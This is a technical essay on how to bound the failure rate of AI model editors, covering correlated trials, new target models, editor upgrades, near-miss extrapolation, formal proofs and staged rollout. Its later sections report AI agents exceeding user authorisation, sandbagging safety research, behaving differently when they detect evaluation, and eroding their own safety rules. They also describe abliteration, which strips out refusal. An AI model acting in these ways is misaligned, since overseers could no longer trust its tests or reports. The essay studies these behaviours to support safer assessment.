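In the earlier worst-case calculation, an assessor who initially gave a 50% probability that the makers had reached their goal of 0.01% could be at least 95% confident in the 1% claim after 300 clean edits. If the assessor also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between trials, the guaranteed confidence drops to 87%. It peaks at about 90% after about 650 clean edits, then falls to 33% after 30,000.

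More clean trials can make an editor look worse, because even an excellent editor with a failure rate of 0.01% would probably fail at least once in 30,000 independent edits. A mediocre editor whose trials all turn out alike is more likely to pass them all, so it becomes the better explanation as the clean record grows. Salako and Zhao suggest realistic ways this could happen, such as tests that are all unusually easy or checks that miss failures. A company that reported 30,000 clean edits on the same six models should probably expect questions about both.

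A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In one example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor sees 100,000 clean tests. The 99% upper bound is 0.0047% if the assessor is certain the tests are independent, but 10% if the assessor assigns a 0.35% prior probability to positive correlation.

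Salako and Zhao found two situations in which confidence does not eventually collapse. The first is when the system might be perfect, since perfection would explain a clean record of any length. Even then, on this worst-case reasoning, someone who gives a 10% probability to the editor never failing and 5% to positive correlation can never be more than 67% confident in the 1% claim. The second is when the record has a few early failures, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out the possibility that all trials turn out alike. A long record with one early failure can therefore support more confidence than one with no failures.

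The model links each test only to the one before, so it describes edits grouped by target model only crudely. I wouldn't use its figures to accept or reject an editor. But it does show that an assessor who suspects the trials are all easy in the same way needs a different kind of evidence, because repeating similar trials cannot remove that suspicion.

### More models or more edits

Trials on more models provide some of that evidence. Extra edits on the same model soon stop helping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of observations from a single group that are worth $n_0$ independent ones:

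$$\frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1-n_0\rho}$$

This grows without bound as $n_0$ approaches $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.1$, no number of edits on one model is worth ten independent trials. Fifty edits are worth 8.5, and 1,000 are worth 9.9. Six models can therefore never be worth more than 60 trials, and the company already has the equivalent of 51.

Suppose the company had spread its 300 edits over more models, and all of them were clean. At $\rho = 0.1$, the results would be:

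| Design | Effective number of trials | Bound on the average failure rate | Bound on the share of models that always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models, 50 edits each | 51 | 1.1% to 6.1% | 39% |
| 30 models, 10 edits each | 158 | 1.1% to 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 models, 3 edits each | 250 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 300 models, 1 edit each | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The ranges in the third column cover every way in which models could differ at this correlation. With six models, the bound depends heavily on how they differ, which nobody knows, whereas with 100 it is about 1.1% in every case. Making only one edit per model removes this dependence.

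Each new model has a cost, since someone has to obtain it, run the baseline tests and set the tolerance. If preparing a model costs as much as $c$ edits, the number of edits per model that gives the largest effective sample size for the money is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

At $\rho = 0.1$, this is $3\sqrt{c}$. If preparing a model takes as much work as four edits, the best plan is to make six edits on each model. Fifty edits per model would be best only if preparation took as much work as 278 edits, which is hard to believe when a single edit can take an agent 20 hours.

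The models must also be different enough to count separately. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one open model share nearly all their weights, so if the editor has trouble with the original, it will probably have trouble with most of them. The design effect then applies to families of models, and a company that tests 100 models from three families has closer to three observations than to 100.

Testing many edits on one model still makes sense for a user who plans to keep editing that model. Three clean edits are weak evidence of reliability, because if 10% of edits on that model fail, all three would still succeed 73% of the time.

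### The same requests on every model

Requests can cluster too. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models as agents on 24 tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey or fixing a reported bug. Each model attempted every task once with full information and once with a correction partway through. It also attempted the 12 tasks that change the state of a system twice more, with the system giving an ambiguous reply each time. That makes 72 episodes per model and 1,080 in all, which Zhu and colleagues describe as "not 1,080 independent problems."

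Suppose an agent safety test had the same design and none of its 1,080 episodes failed. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.28% on the failure rate. But if the task alone determined the outcome, there would be only 24 independent observations and the bound would be 12%. If the model alone determined it, there would be 15 and the bound would be 18%. In the actual test, results varied widely between models. With full information, two models completed 22 of the 24 tasks and three completed none.

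The company in the running example may have done something similar by writing 50 requests and using them on all six models. This would be a serious weakness for an editor like ROME, which collapsed two different models on nearly the same requests. If the request alone determines whether an edit fails, the 300 trials amount to only 50 independent observations, and the bound is 5.8%. Adding models would not lower the bound. In the design with 100 models, using the same three requests on each would leave three observations and a bound of 63%.

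A tester should draw new requests for each model, so that no single model or request accounts for many of the trials. Repeating requests is better for comparing two editors, because both face the same difficulties and the difference between them is easier to see. *Who Gets Named* uses this approach to compare models that answered the same prompts. When a company reports a bound on the failure rate, it should state how many different requests it used as well as how many models.

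## Applying the record to a new target model or a new version of the editor

Testing more models helps only if the user's model resembles them. The forecast for a seventh model assumed that it was exchangeable with the six the company tested, and a user often already knows that it isn't. The company's six might all be small open chat models, while the user has a much larger one with an architecture that did not exist when the trials ran. This difference between the conditions of the trials and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. If the company also improves its editor every few months, the version it sells will usually have little or no record of its own.

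### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

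Engineers had considered protecting this conversion but decided against it, apparently because they thought the value could never get that large. They were right about Ariane 4's trajectory, so no number of further Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the fault. According to the board, a ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed it, but nobody ran one.

The prompts that triggered ROME's bug in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J could not trigger it in Llama2-7b, so thousands of clean edits on Llama2-7b would have been no evidence about whether the bug occurred in the other two models.

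### How results differ between target models

Few studies run one AI agent on several target models, and most of those measure whether the requested change worked. Their results show how much an editor's performance can vary from one model to another, but they are only indirect evidence about damage elsewhere in the edited model.

Hu and colleagues had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B and the larger Qwen3.5-9B for the same seven benchmarks. The three mathematics runs on the small model gained 29, 5 and 27 points. All three changed the same matrix, but one altered 1,023 weights and another almost two million. On the 9B model, Astra's best mathematics candidate gained 29.7 points on the development problems, which Astra could practise on, but lost 0.35 points on held-out problems. Astra had already discarded the candidate without seeing the held-out result. The development gain was the best of many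 attempts, so some of it was probably luck. The 9B model also solved 97.7% of the held-out problems before any edit, so it had little room to improve.

Improvements also carried over unevenly from one task to another. One mathematics edit to the small model raised its score by 20 points on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 12 on instruction following and by 3 on hard science questions. The model's score on scientific coding stayed at zero. Some other edits lowered scores on tasks they were not meant for. These comparisons are the closest that Hu and colleagues come to measuring side effects, and they cover four edited models and a few benchmarks. The comparisons did not include tests of refusal or any other safety behaviour.

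The study by Fan and colleagues is harder to interpret because each model edited itself, so the editor and the target changed together. When Qwen3.5-9B cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero while Qwen3.5-27B improved, either the 9B model was easier to break or it was a worse editor. The session logs are evidence for the second explanation. The 9B model added random noise to its weights, whereas the 27B model measured its internal states and edited along a direction it found in them. Astra's edits to the same 9B model in Hu and colleagues' experiments also support the second explanation, since no held-out score on the task being edited fell by more than about one point. Separating the two explanations would require running each editor on each target.

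Fan and colleagues tested the models' edits of themselves only on mathematics. A fall to zero is clearly damage, but the 27B model's gain of 6.6 points could have come with losses elsewhere that this test would not detect. Their repair experiment did measure one side effect. After they corrupted a copy of the 27B model so that it solved nothing, the model's repair brought accuracy back to 33%. Its fix to the corrupted matrix would have restored accuracy to 55% on its own, but the model also clipped large weights in 19 healthy matrices, which lowered accuracy by 22 points.

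Even closely related models can respond differently to the same recipe. In *Keel*, a second paper with several of the same authors, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to stop thinking loops by removing the average difference between a model's internal states on failed and correct answers. This produced a usable edit on Qwen3.5-0.8B, but no edit passed the recipe's own accuracy check on Qwen3.5-2B, which has the same layout with wider layers.

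Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, measured harm as well as repair. They planted faults in image-recognition models, such as flipped filters or reordered channels, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find and undo them. In 183 runs, no edit lowered a model's score on its task by more than 0.03 points. At most 150 of those runs changed a model, because the agent left 21 fault-free models unchanged and missed 12 faults without changing anything. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would then put the upper bound on the rate of harmful edits at about 2%.

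The repair rate varied much more. The agent repaired all 15 faults in the first round on a model that labels the regions of an image, but only seven of 15 on an object detector. On the other models, it had repaired flipped filters every time they were the only fault, but on the detector it failed in all three attempts. Most of the models stored the average and spread of their internal signals from training, and the agent located faults by finding the first layer where the current signals differed. The detector also stored these statistics, but they did not describe its own signals. Few people would think to check for this when comparing a new target model with the tested ones.

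### Side effects that change direction

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that side effects depend on the target model. Abliteration is the popular name for editing a model's weights to remove the direction behind refusal. Fafuła compared the original and abliterated versions of two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Both abliterated versions came from the same publisher. Each version predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, five times per share and week, which gave 21,600 predictions across the four versions. The original models never refused this task, so any difference after the edit was a side effect.

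| Behaviour | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |
| Choice of a one-week horizon over a longer one | almost unchanged | down 42 points |

Both edited models became more optimistic, but their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. If a tester had allowed a change of 0.05 in confidence, the Gemma edit would have passed that check and the Qwen edit would have failed it. Both versions of Gemma chose one week almost every time, so the horizon question could hardly have detected a shift towards shorter horizons in that model. A tester who measured the sensitivity of the checks on the old models should therefore measure it again on the new one.

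The 21,600 predictions come from only two edits, so they show that side effects can differ between models but not how often they do. Fafuła used a single task, in Polish, with the model always playing a fund's research director, and the optimism might not extend to other subjects. An apparent side effect can also come from the files packaged with the weights. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled the prompt, so Fafuła discarded the first run and repeated it with the original file.

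### Reweighting the old trials

If the user's edits differ from the trials only in their mix, the assessor can adjust for that. Sort the trials into groups, such as types of request or sizes of model. Let $n_j$ be the number of clean trials in group $j$, and $q_j$ the share of the user's edits that will fall in that group. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use is then about

$$3 \times \max_j \frac{q_j}{n_j}$$

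The formula assumes the worst case the record allows, in which all failures occur in the group with the fewest trials relative to its share of use. When the trials have the same mix as the planned edits, the formula reduces to the rule of three.

Suppose 270 of the company's 300 edits removed an unwanted behaviour and 30 restored refusals that a model had lost. A user who plans equal numbers of each gets an upper bound on the failure rate of $3 \times 0.5/30$, or 5%. Sixty clean trials split equally between the two kinds of edit would give the same bound.

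A group with no trials has $n_j = 0$ and no bound on its failure rate. A new target model is such a group, and all of the user's edits fall in it. Reweighting can work only if the assessor describes models by features that the new model shares with the tested ones, such as size and architecture, and assumes that no other difference between the models affects the failure rate. The object detector shows how that assumption can be wrong.

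A new model may also lie outside the tested range. If the largest tested model has 9 billion parameters and the user's has 400 billion, reweighting the old trials can't make up for the lack of trials on large models. Extrapolating would require an estimate of how the failure rate changes with model size, which can't be made from a record with no failures.

### Discounting them

A simpler approach is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Statisticians call the Bayesian version a power prior, because it raises the chance of the old results to a power between 0 and 1. With a weight of $a$, the chance of $n$ clean trials goes from $(1-p)^n$ to $(1-p)^{an}$, the same as for $an$ trials.

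| Weight of each old trial | What 300 are worth | Bound without new trials | New clean trials needed to claim 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 0 |
| ½ | 150 | 2.0% | 149 |
| ¼ | 75 | 3.9% | 224 |
| 1/10 | 30 | 9.5% | 269 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 299 |

At half weight, the company would need 149 new clean edits on the user's model to claim a failure rate of 1%. If the old record turns out to be irrelevant, those edits provide only 78% confidence instead of the usual 95%. An editor that damages the new model in 1% of edits has a 22% chance of completing 149 trials without a failure, compared with 5% for the full 299.

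The weight cannot be calculated from these results. If the new trials are also clean, they agree with the old ones, but they would probably be clean even if the new model's failure rate were several times higher but still small. The assessor therefore has to justify the weight by arguing how alike the models are.

A fixed discount also gives absurd results for long records. At a weight of one tenth, 30,000 clean edits on the old models would count as 3,000 and put the bound on the failure rate at 0.1% for a model that nobody has edited. Ariane 4's flights gave no evidence about the fault that mattered on Ariane 5, so counting each one as a tenth of an Ariane 5 flight would have been wrong.

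### Allowing for a model outside experience

Another approach is to estimate the chance that the old record does not apply at all. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 95% chance that the new model resembles the tested ones and a 5% chance that it lies outside tested experience. In the first case the assessor uses the company's 1% bound, and in the second assumes the worst, that every edit fails. The chance that the next edit fails is then at most about

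$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 6\%$$

This mixes a confidence bound with a personal probability, so it is only a rough guide. But nearly all of the 6% comes from the 5% doubt, which further edits on the old models cannot reduce, so even a million clean ones would leave the figure at 5%.

A few clean edits on the new model quickly reduce the worst-case chance that the next one fails. A single clean edit rules out the possibility that every edit fails. If the assessor then assumes the least favourable failure rate in the second case, given the trials so far, the chance drops from 6% to about 2.3% after one clean edit and about 1.2% after ten. Even for an assessor who began with a 50% doubt, it would be about 3.6% after ten.

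Ten clean edits are good evidence against gross failure, which was Ariane 5's problem, but they do little to rule out a small failure rate. An editor that fails 3% of the time on the new model has a 74% chance of passing all ten. A user who needs 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% still needs most of a full test. The initial 5% doubt about a new kind of model also needs justification. It may well be too low, because one of the four public models that Li, Cai and colleagues used, the detector, behaved quite unlike the other three.

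### What safety standards require

Engineers often justify reusing an old component by arguing that it is "proven in use", but safety standards limit when they may do so. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts the argument only for a component with a clearly restricted and specified function, and only for the specific configuration that was used when the record was built up. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Where they differ, the engineers must show by analysis and testing that dangerous faults are still unlikely enough.

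Under the standard's statistical guidance for software, past demands should also have the same distribution as future ones, runs should be independent with respect to the cause of failure, and there must be an adequate way to detect failures. When the target model is new, all three conditions are in doubt for the company's 300 edits. An AI agent may not even qualify as a component with a clearly restricted function, since it can make almost any change to the weights, though ROME would be more likely to qualify.

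For functions in its most demanding safety class, ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires a component to have about 1.2 billion hours of service without a safety-related incident to support a rate below one per billion hours. This is the zero-failure formula at 70% confidence, since $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.2$. At that confidence level, 120 clean edits would support a claimed failure rate of 1%. Carmakers accept a lower confidence level than the 95% used here, but they also have to show that the component and its use have not changed in ways that matter. The company cannot show that for a new target model.

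### When a new version may inherit a record

An editor that failed and was then patched should start its count again. The case is less clear when an editor with a clean record gets an upgrade that its makers believe makes it better. For this case, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use a conservative Bayesian method to combine the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new one is better. Salako, Strigini and Zhao, in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extend the approach to more general claims of improvement.

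A simplified example shows why this confidence needs care. Suppose each version's failure rate is either 0.01% or just over 1%. Before any trials, the assessor thinks the old version is equally likely to have either rate, and is 95% sure that the new version is no worse. After 300 clean edits by the old version, the probability that it has the lower rate rises to 95%.

In the worst case, the new version has an 86% chance of being good, which is lower than the 90% you get by multiplying the two figures. The new version can be worse only if the old one was good. The clean record makes it more likely that the old one was good, so it also raises the probability that the upgrade made things worse, from 5% to 9.5%.

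The old record still reduces the number of new trials needed. In this example, the new version needs 117 clean trials of its own to bring the probability that it is good back to at least 95%, compared with 317 without the old record.

A belief that the new version is better must also concern the right task. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of improving Qwen3.5-0.8B at spatial reasoning. One was the MIT team's published edit for thinking loops. The other was an adapter, a small trained add-on whose smallest version had 0.09% as many parameters as the model. They then tested an untrained skill, working out which of two points or products is closer to a third.

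| | Written edit | Trained adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Directions relative to an observer | 22% | 94% to 100% |
| Positions described in a chain of statements | 34% | 95% to 99% |
| Closest point on a map | 94% | 0% to 2% |
| Most similar product | 92% | 0% to 2% |

Adapters like these do far better than written edits on the requested tasks, so a company that switched to them could honestly call the new version a great improvement. But the adapters also made the model answer distance questions as if they were about direction. Asked to choose between B and C, for example, it answered "upper-right". Each adapter came from a single training run on one small model, so the failure may not be typical. Still, the written edit's clean record on distance questions would not have helped anyone predict it.

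If the editor is a fixed algorithm, the company can sometimes show directly that the old version's record applies to the new one. It can give both versions the same 300 requests and compare the edited weights. If the weights are identical every time, the old results hold for the new version on those requests, with no need for a statistical argument. An upgrade that only makes the code faster might pass this test, but an AI agent never could, because even the same version takes different routes on different attempts.

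### An editor whose conduct depends on the task

When the editor is an AI agent, its version includes the language model inside it, and replacing that model can change the editor's behaviour in several ways at once. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed what the user authorised. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. A user worried about an editor that changes more than it should would probably have welcomed the upgrade.

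An upgrade could also make an agent worse at the work its users need. For example, a new language model might do poorer work on tasks that people describe as safety research, without disclosing that it is doing so.

Removing a backdoor or restoring refusals is safety work, so this could matter a lot for an editor built on such a model. In a trial, the problem would first appear as an edit that doesn't make the requested change. But an agent that does poor work without admitting it might also skip the tests that would have caught a side effect.

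The wording of a request could therefore be part of the conditions of use. If the company described its 300 edits as routine engineering, the record may not apply when a user explains that the model is dangerous, even with the same editor and target model. A tester can check by giving the agent matched requests under both descriptions. If the agent completed 16% of tasks under one description and 10% under the other, the tester would need about 490 independent tasks under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

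The agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. According to Transformer, an AI news publication, Astra can detect when it is being evaluated and mentions this in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests less useful. If an agent edits more carefully when it recognises a trial, 30,000 clean trials are evidence only of how it edits under those conditions. To learn how it edits on ordinary jobs, the company would have to make trials look like those jobs, or run the full set of checks on a random sample of models already edited at customers' request.

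## Reaching lower failure rates than trial counts can show

If the company can run its checks on a sample of customers' edited models, it can also run them on every one and restore the original weights wherever it finds damage. Users then face only the damage that the checks miss. This can cost far less than running more trials, which soon becomes too expensive because supporting a claimed severe-damage rate of 0.001% takes almost 300,000 clean trials.

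### Checking every edit in use

Suppose an editor has passed 299 clean trials, with checks that catch 95% of unwanted changes. The trials put an upper bound of 1% on $p \times Se$, the rate at which the checks find damage. Edits that do damage and still pass occur at the rate $p \times (1-Se)$, so the upper bound on that rate is

$$0.01 \times \frac{1-Se}{Se} = 0.01 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.05\%$$

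Showing a rate this low with trials alone would take about 6,000 clean edits, using the same checks. A user who accepts a 5% chance of any lasting damage could make 97 edits instead of about five. The bound depends heavily on the checks' sensitivity, falling to 0.01% if they catch 99% of changes but staying at 1% if they catch half.

Someone has to keep the original weights and finish the checks before anyone relies on the edited model. The editor also must not have access to the checks. If it can retry until an edit passes, it will tend to produce damage that the checks miss, as happened with Golnari and Sanei's guard sentences.

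The calculation also assumes that the 95% applies to whatever damage the editor does. Suppose one edit in ten causes a kind of change that the checks never detect. All 299 trials will probably come back clean, every later edit will pass, and a tenth of the edited models will be damaged. The later checks add nothing here because they miss the same damage the trials missed. Planted changes are unlikely to expose the problem, since people who didn't think to check for a kind of damage probably didn't think to plant it either.

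In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) found that tests can miss a surviving skill even in tiny networks. They trained 160 networks with four or five inputs and edited them to remove a skill. Three of the edited networks passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but a solver then found inputs on which the skill survived. All three would have passed the same grid again after release. The skill survived on less than about 0.00015% of the possible inputs, so ordinary use would seldom reach them, but someone looking for them might. Tests could miss a side effect in the same way.

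A second set of checks helps if it catches changes that the first set misses. Two sets that each catch 90% of changes together miss only 1% if their misses are independent. If 5% of changes are invisible to both sets and their other misses are independent, they together miss 5.3%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce road testing for driver-assistance systems and likewise concludes that redundant components justify less testing only if they have no failure modes in common.

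Sensitivity also depends on the editor. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) points out that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness without considering the vehicle it monitors. A new version of an editor may do a different kind of damage, so the company should measure sensitivity again after each upgrade.

### Extrapolating from near misses

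Counting each trial as clean or not discards information about how close it came to failing. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, uses that information. The tester sets a threshold $u$ below the tolerance $L$, fits a curve to the damage $D$ in the $k$ edits out of $n$ that exceeded the threshold, and extends the curve to the tolerance:

$$P(D > L) \approx \frac{k}{n}\left(1+\xi\,\frac{L-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

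Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. Suppose the tolerance is a two-point drop in accuracy, and 30 of the company's 300 edits caused drops of more than one point, exceeding it by 0.2 points on average. The estimated failure rate depends heavily on $\xi$:

| Shape of the tail | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| $\xi = -0.2$ (damage has a maximum) | 0.001% |
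| $\xi = 0$ (exponential) | 0.07% |
| $\xi = 0.2$ (heavy tail) | 0.17% |

Thirty edits are too few to tell these apart, since the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.18. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such estimates use only the observations beyond the threshold, so the effective sample is much smaller than the full sample. Still, all three estimates are well below the 1% bound from counting, which explains the method's appeal.

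Most of the experience comes from road safety, where near-collisions are common and collisions are rare. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, estimated the frequency of rear-end collisions from a 250,000 km field test, and their estimate was reasonable compared with crash statistics. The results depend heavily on how closeness is measured. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, found that measuring how near a car came to the point where a collision is unavoidable worked better than using a measure tied to the collision itself. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, later used the approach to estimate the average time between failures from Volvo field data.

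*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near-miss measures are good for ranking dangers but unreliable for estimating absolute risk, because many close calls end safely and the assumptions about the tail are hard to verify. Betschinske and colleagues consider the method very promising but warn that it works only if its mathematical assumptions hold for the chosen measure.

For a model editor, extrapolation is defensible when damage varies in degree and large drops have the same causes as small ones. A gradual loss of accuracy or of refusals might meet these conditions. ROME's collapses would not have met them, because the bug that caused them affected only a separate group of requests. If a tester's 300 trials had included none of those requests, the tester would have extrapolated from edits that the bug could not affect.

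The measurements must also be precise. With a standard error of 1.2 points, as in some of Fan and colleagues' checks, about 60 of 300 edits would show a drop of more than one point even if no edit had changed anything. The fitted tail would then mostly describe noise. The standard theory also assumes independent observations, but edits on the same model may be clustered.

The threshold is also hard to choose. A low threshold includes ordinary edits that may not follow the tail's pattern, while a high one leaves too few edits to fit. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) chooses the threshold by comparing the fitted model's predictions with the observations. A company should at least report its estimate for several thresholds and, if the estimates differ widely, consider going back to counting trials.

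### Choosing hard cases on purpose

A tester might instead pick the models and requests most likely to go wrong, but a clean record on those does not by itself show a lower overall failure rate than the same number of clean random trials would. If 299 hard edits are all clean, the failure rate on hard edits is at most 1%. The overall rate is also at most 1% if other edits are no more likely to fail, but 299 clean random trials would have shown that without the assumption.

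A lower bound requires a stronger assumption about how much harder the chosen cases are. Let $h$ be the share of hard edits in ordinary use, and suppose they fail at least $r$ times as often as the rest. Then

$$p \le 0.01\left(h + \frac{1-h}{r}\right)$$

If hard edits make up 5% of use and fail ten times as often as other edits, the bound is about 0.15%. But the tester can't learn the ratio $r$ between the two failure rates from a record with no failures. The tester has to estimate it from earlier editors or from an understanding of how edits go wrong, and the estimate may not carry over from one model to another, as ROME's bug showed.

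The failure rate on hard cases doesn't estimate the average rate either. ROME's collapse rate on GPT-2-XL was about 100 times higher on requests written to provoke collapses than on an ordinary dataset. To convert one rate into the other, a tester would have to weight the results as Kim and colleagues did with their mathematics templates, but real conditions vary in many more ways than a template with a few adjustable parts. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that used deliberately difficult routes to justify a specific reduction in road testing. They add that a route may correlate with failures without causing them.

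As an exception, they allow testers to leave out conditions in which a system is guaranteed to be inactive. This would suit the gated edits described earlier, which change nothing unless a trigger appears. The tester could use only prompts that contain the trigger, provided the gate is exactly zero on all other text.

### Proving what an edit does

That guarantee is a simple example of a proof, which can cover inputs that nobody tests. Uddin and colleagues prove more complicated claims about small networks, namely that an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a given region. Their exact method writes the network as equations with exact fractions and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the claim. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the claim is proved.

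One of their networks is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that reads six tokens and represents each as eight numbers. The edit switched off an attention head and three neurons. The proof covered every possible sequence of tokens and held even if the numbers representing the tokens shifted by up to about 0.016. It also showed that the skill that was meant to survive could tolerate shifts of 0.034 before the edit but only 0.013 afterwards.

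Solving time rises steeply with network size. For a version with one attention head, the solver took 40 seconds to prove a claim about the unedited network without shifts and 230 seconds with them. The query with shifts exceeded the five-minute limit when the network used 12 numbers per token instead of eight, and Qwen3.5-0.8B uses 1,024 numbers per token.

For a standard transformer with two layers and 64 numbers per token, Uddin and colleagues switched to a method that passes upper and lower limits through the network. This method never proves a false claim, though it may fail to prove a true one. The guarantees held for shifts in the representation of up to 0.0091 for the removed skill and 0.0079 for the preserved one. Replacing a single token shifts the representation about 324 times as far as the proof allows, so the guarantees don't cover reworded prompts.

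The method also needs a rule that decides whether the skill is present. "The input contains more opening than closing quotation marks" is such a rule, but nobody has one for "the model refuses harmful requests", so a company selling safety repairs for language models can't yet get this kind of certificate.

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite set of tests chosen by a fixed rule can certify removal, even if the rule takes earlier answers into account. They add three neurons that produce a narrow spike between two test points. The edited network then passes every test but still has the skill on inputs inside the spike. The theorem does not cover random tests, which can put an upper bound on how much of the input space such spikes fill but can't rule them out.

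A proof is also only as good as its assumptions. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, considers a proof that the probability of a mishap is one in 10 million. If an assessor is 90% confident in the proof and thinks the probability would otherwise be one in 100, the overall probability is

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

or one in 1,000, nearly all of it from doubt about the proof. Rounding is one possible source of such doubt. Uddin and colleagues constructed a claim that was true of the exact network but false of the program that ran it, so they proved many of their claims again with a small safety margin. According to Strigini, safe operation under strict monitoring can gradually reduce the remaining doubt.

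### Widening the editor's authority in stages

The usual way to get that experience is to start small. Bishop and colleagues worked out how quickly a fleet of self-driving vehicles can grow if each period without a mishap is to justify the next. They use the least favourable prior described earlier, so the assessor states only a probability that the system never fails. For a required confidence of 95%, their results give these limits after 300 clean edits:

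| Prior probability that the editor never fails | Further edits allowed |
|---|---|
| 7% | 12 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 72% | 150 |
| 82% | 300 |
| 92% | 1,500 |

If the new edits are also clean, the user can add them to the record and make the next stage larger. An assessor who starts at 50% can increase the total by a fifth each time, so eight stages allow about 990 further edits. Each stage has at most a 5% chance of a failure, but the chance over all eight could still be around 30%. Working in stages lets the user stop after the first failure, before the same fault damages many more models, but it doesn't make the editor any safer.

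To limit losses, a company can start with models that are cheap to replace and cap the number of edits in use that haven't been fully checked. It might first let the editor only propose changes, then apply them to test copies, and finally edit models in service. Each stage changes the conditions of use, so clean edits from an earlier stage may be weaker evidence of reliability in the next.

Growth in use also shortens the time that a clean record covers. If the number of edits per month rises steadily from zero, the total grows with the square of time. A record that supports $k$ times as many future edits as it contains therefore lasts $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ times as long as it took to build. For an assessor with $k = 5$, a clean year covers about the next 17 months, instead of the five years it would cover at a constant rate of use. For one with $k = 0.2$, it covers about five weeks.

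Monitoring has to continue throughout, and it should include near misses. Åsljung's *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* uses an invented case to compare two ways of monitoring an unsafe driving function after release. Extrapolating from near misses exposed people to much less risk than waiting to count actual events. A company could similarly reduce its editor's authority when edits start to come closer to the tolerance, before one exceeds it.

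### When approved edits add up

Damage can accumulate even when each edit is approved individually. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied AI agents that rewrite their own written instructions and keep a new version only if it passes an automatic test. The agents edited text rather than weights, but the approval process is similar.

In one experiment, four overlapping rules stopped an agent from using another person's login details. Deleting one rule usually caused no visible harm because the others still worked. In one case, a test for new harm approved three deletions in a row. The agent then misused login details in 2.5% of runs, within the 5% limit. A weaker model given the same instructions depended more on the missing rules and misused login details in 57.5% of runs.

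Most of these experiments deleted whole rules on purpose. In others, a language model proposed its own changes, and the researchers re-ran 42 edits to safety instructions. A judging model marked seven of the ten accepted edits as relaxing a check, for example by having the agent confirm who owned an account only when it was already in doubt. The judge marked almost the same proportion of the rejected edits this way, 22 of 32. The approval test therefore neither favoured edits that weakened safeguards nor filtered them out.

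More testing sometimes reduced protection. Where a safeguard made the agent less successful at its tasks, approval tests with 20 tasks left all six sets of instructions protected, but tests with 40 tasks left none protected, because the larger tests were better at detecting the real gain from deleting the safeguard. Much larger tests for harm kept the agents within the limit, but in five of six runs, losing one more rule would have taken them past it.

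Preventing the agent from changing its safety text at all worked better. So did approving a new version only if it stayed safe with any single safeguard removed. This second remedy kept all six sets protected in each of the two environments, but it lowered task success by 35 percentage points in one of them.

Because So and colleagues designed the experiments to show how approval tests can fail, the results don't measure how often this happens in practice. Strong models also avoided some of the harms without any written rule. But a model editor could cause the same problem. If a model's refusals and a separate filter both block harmful requests, testing them together won't reveal that an edit has weakened the refusals. The tester should also run the checks with the filter off.
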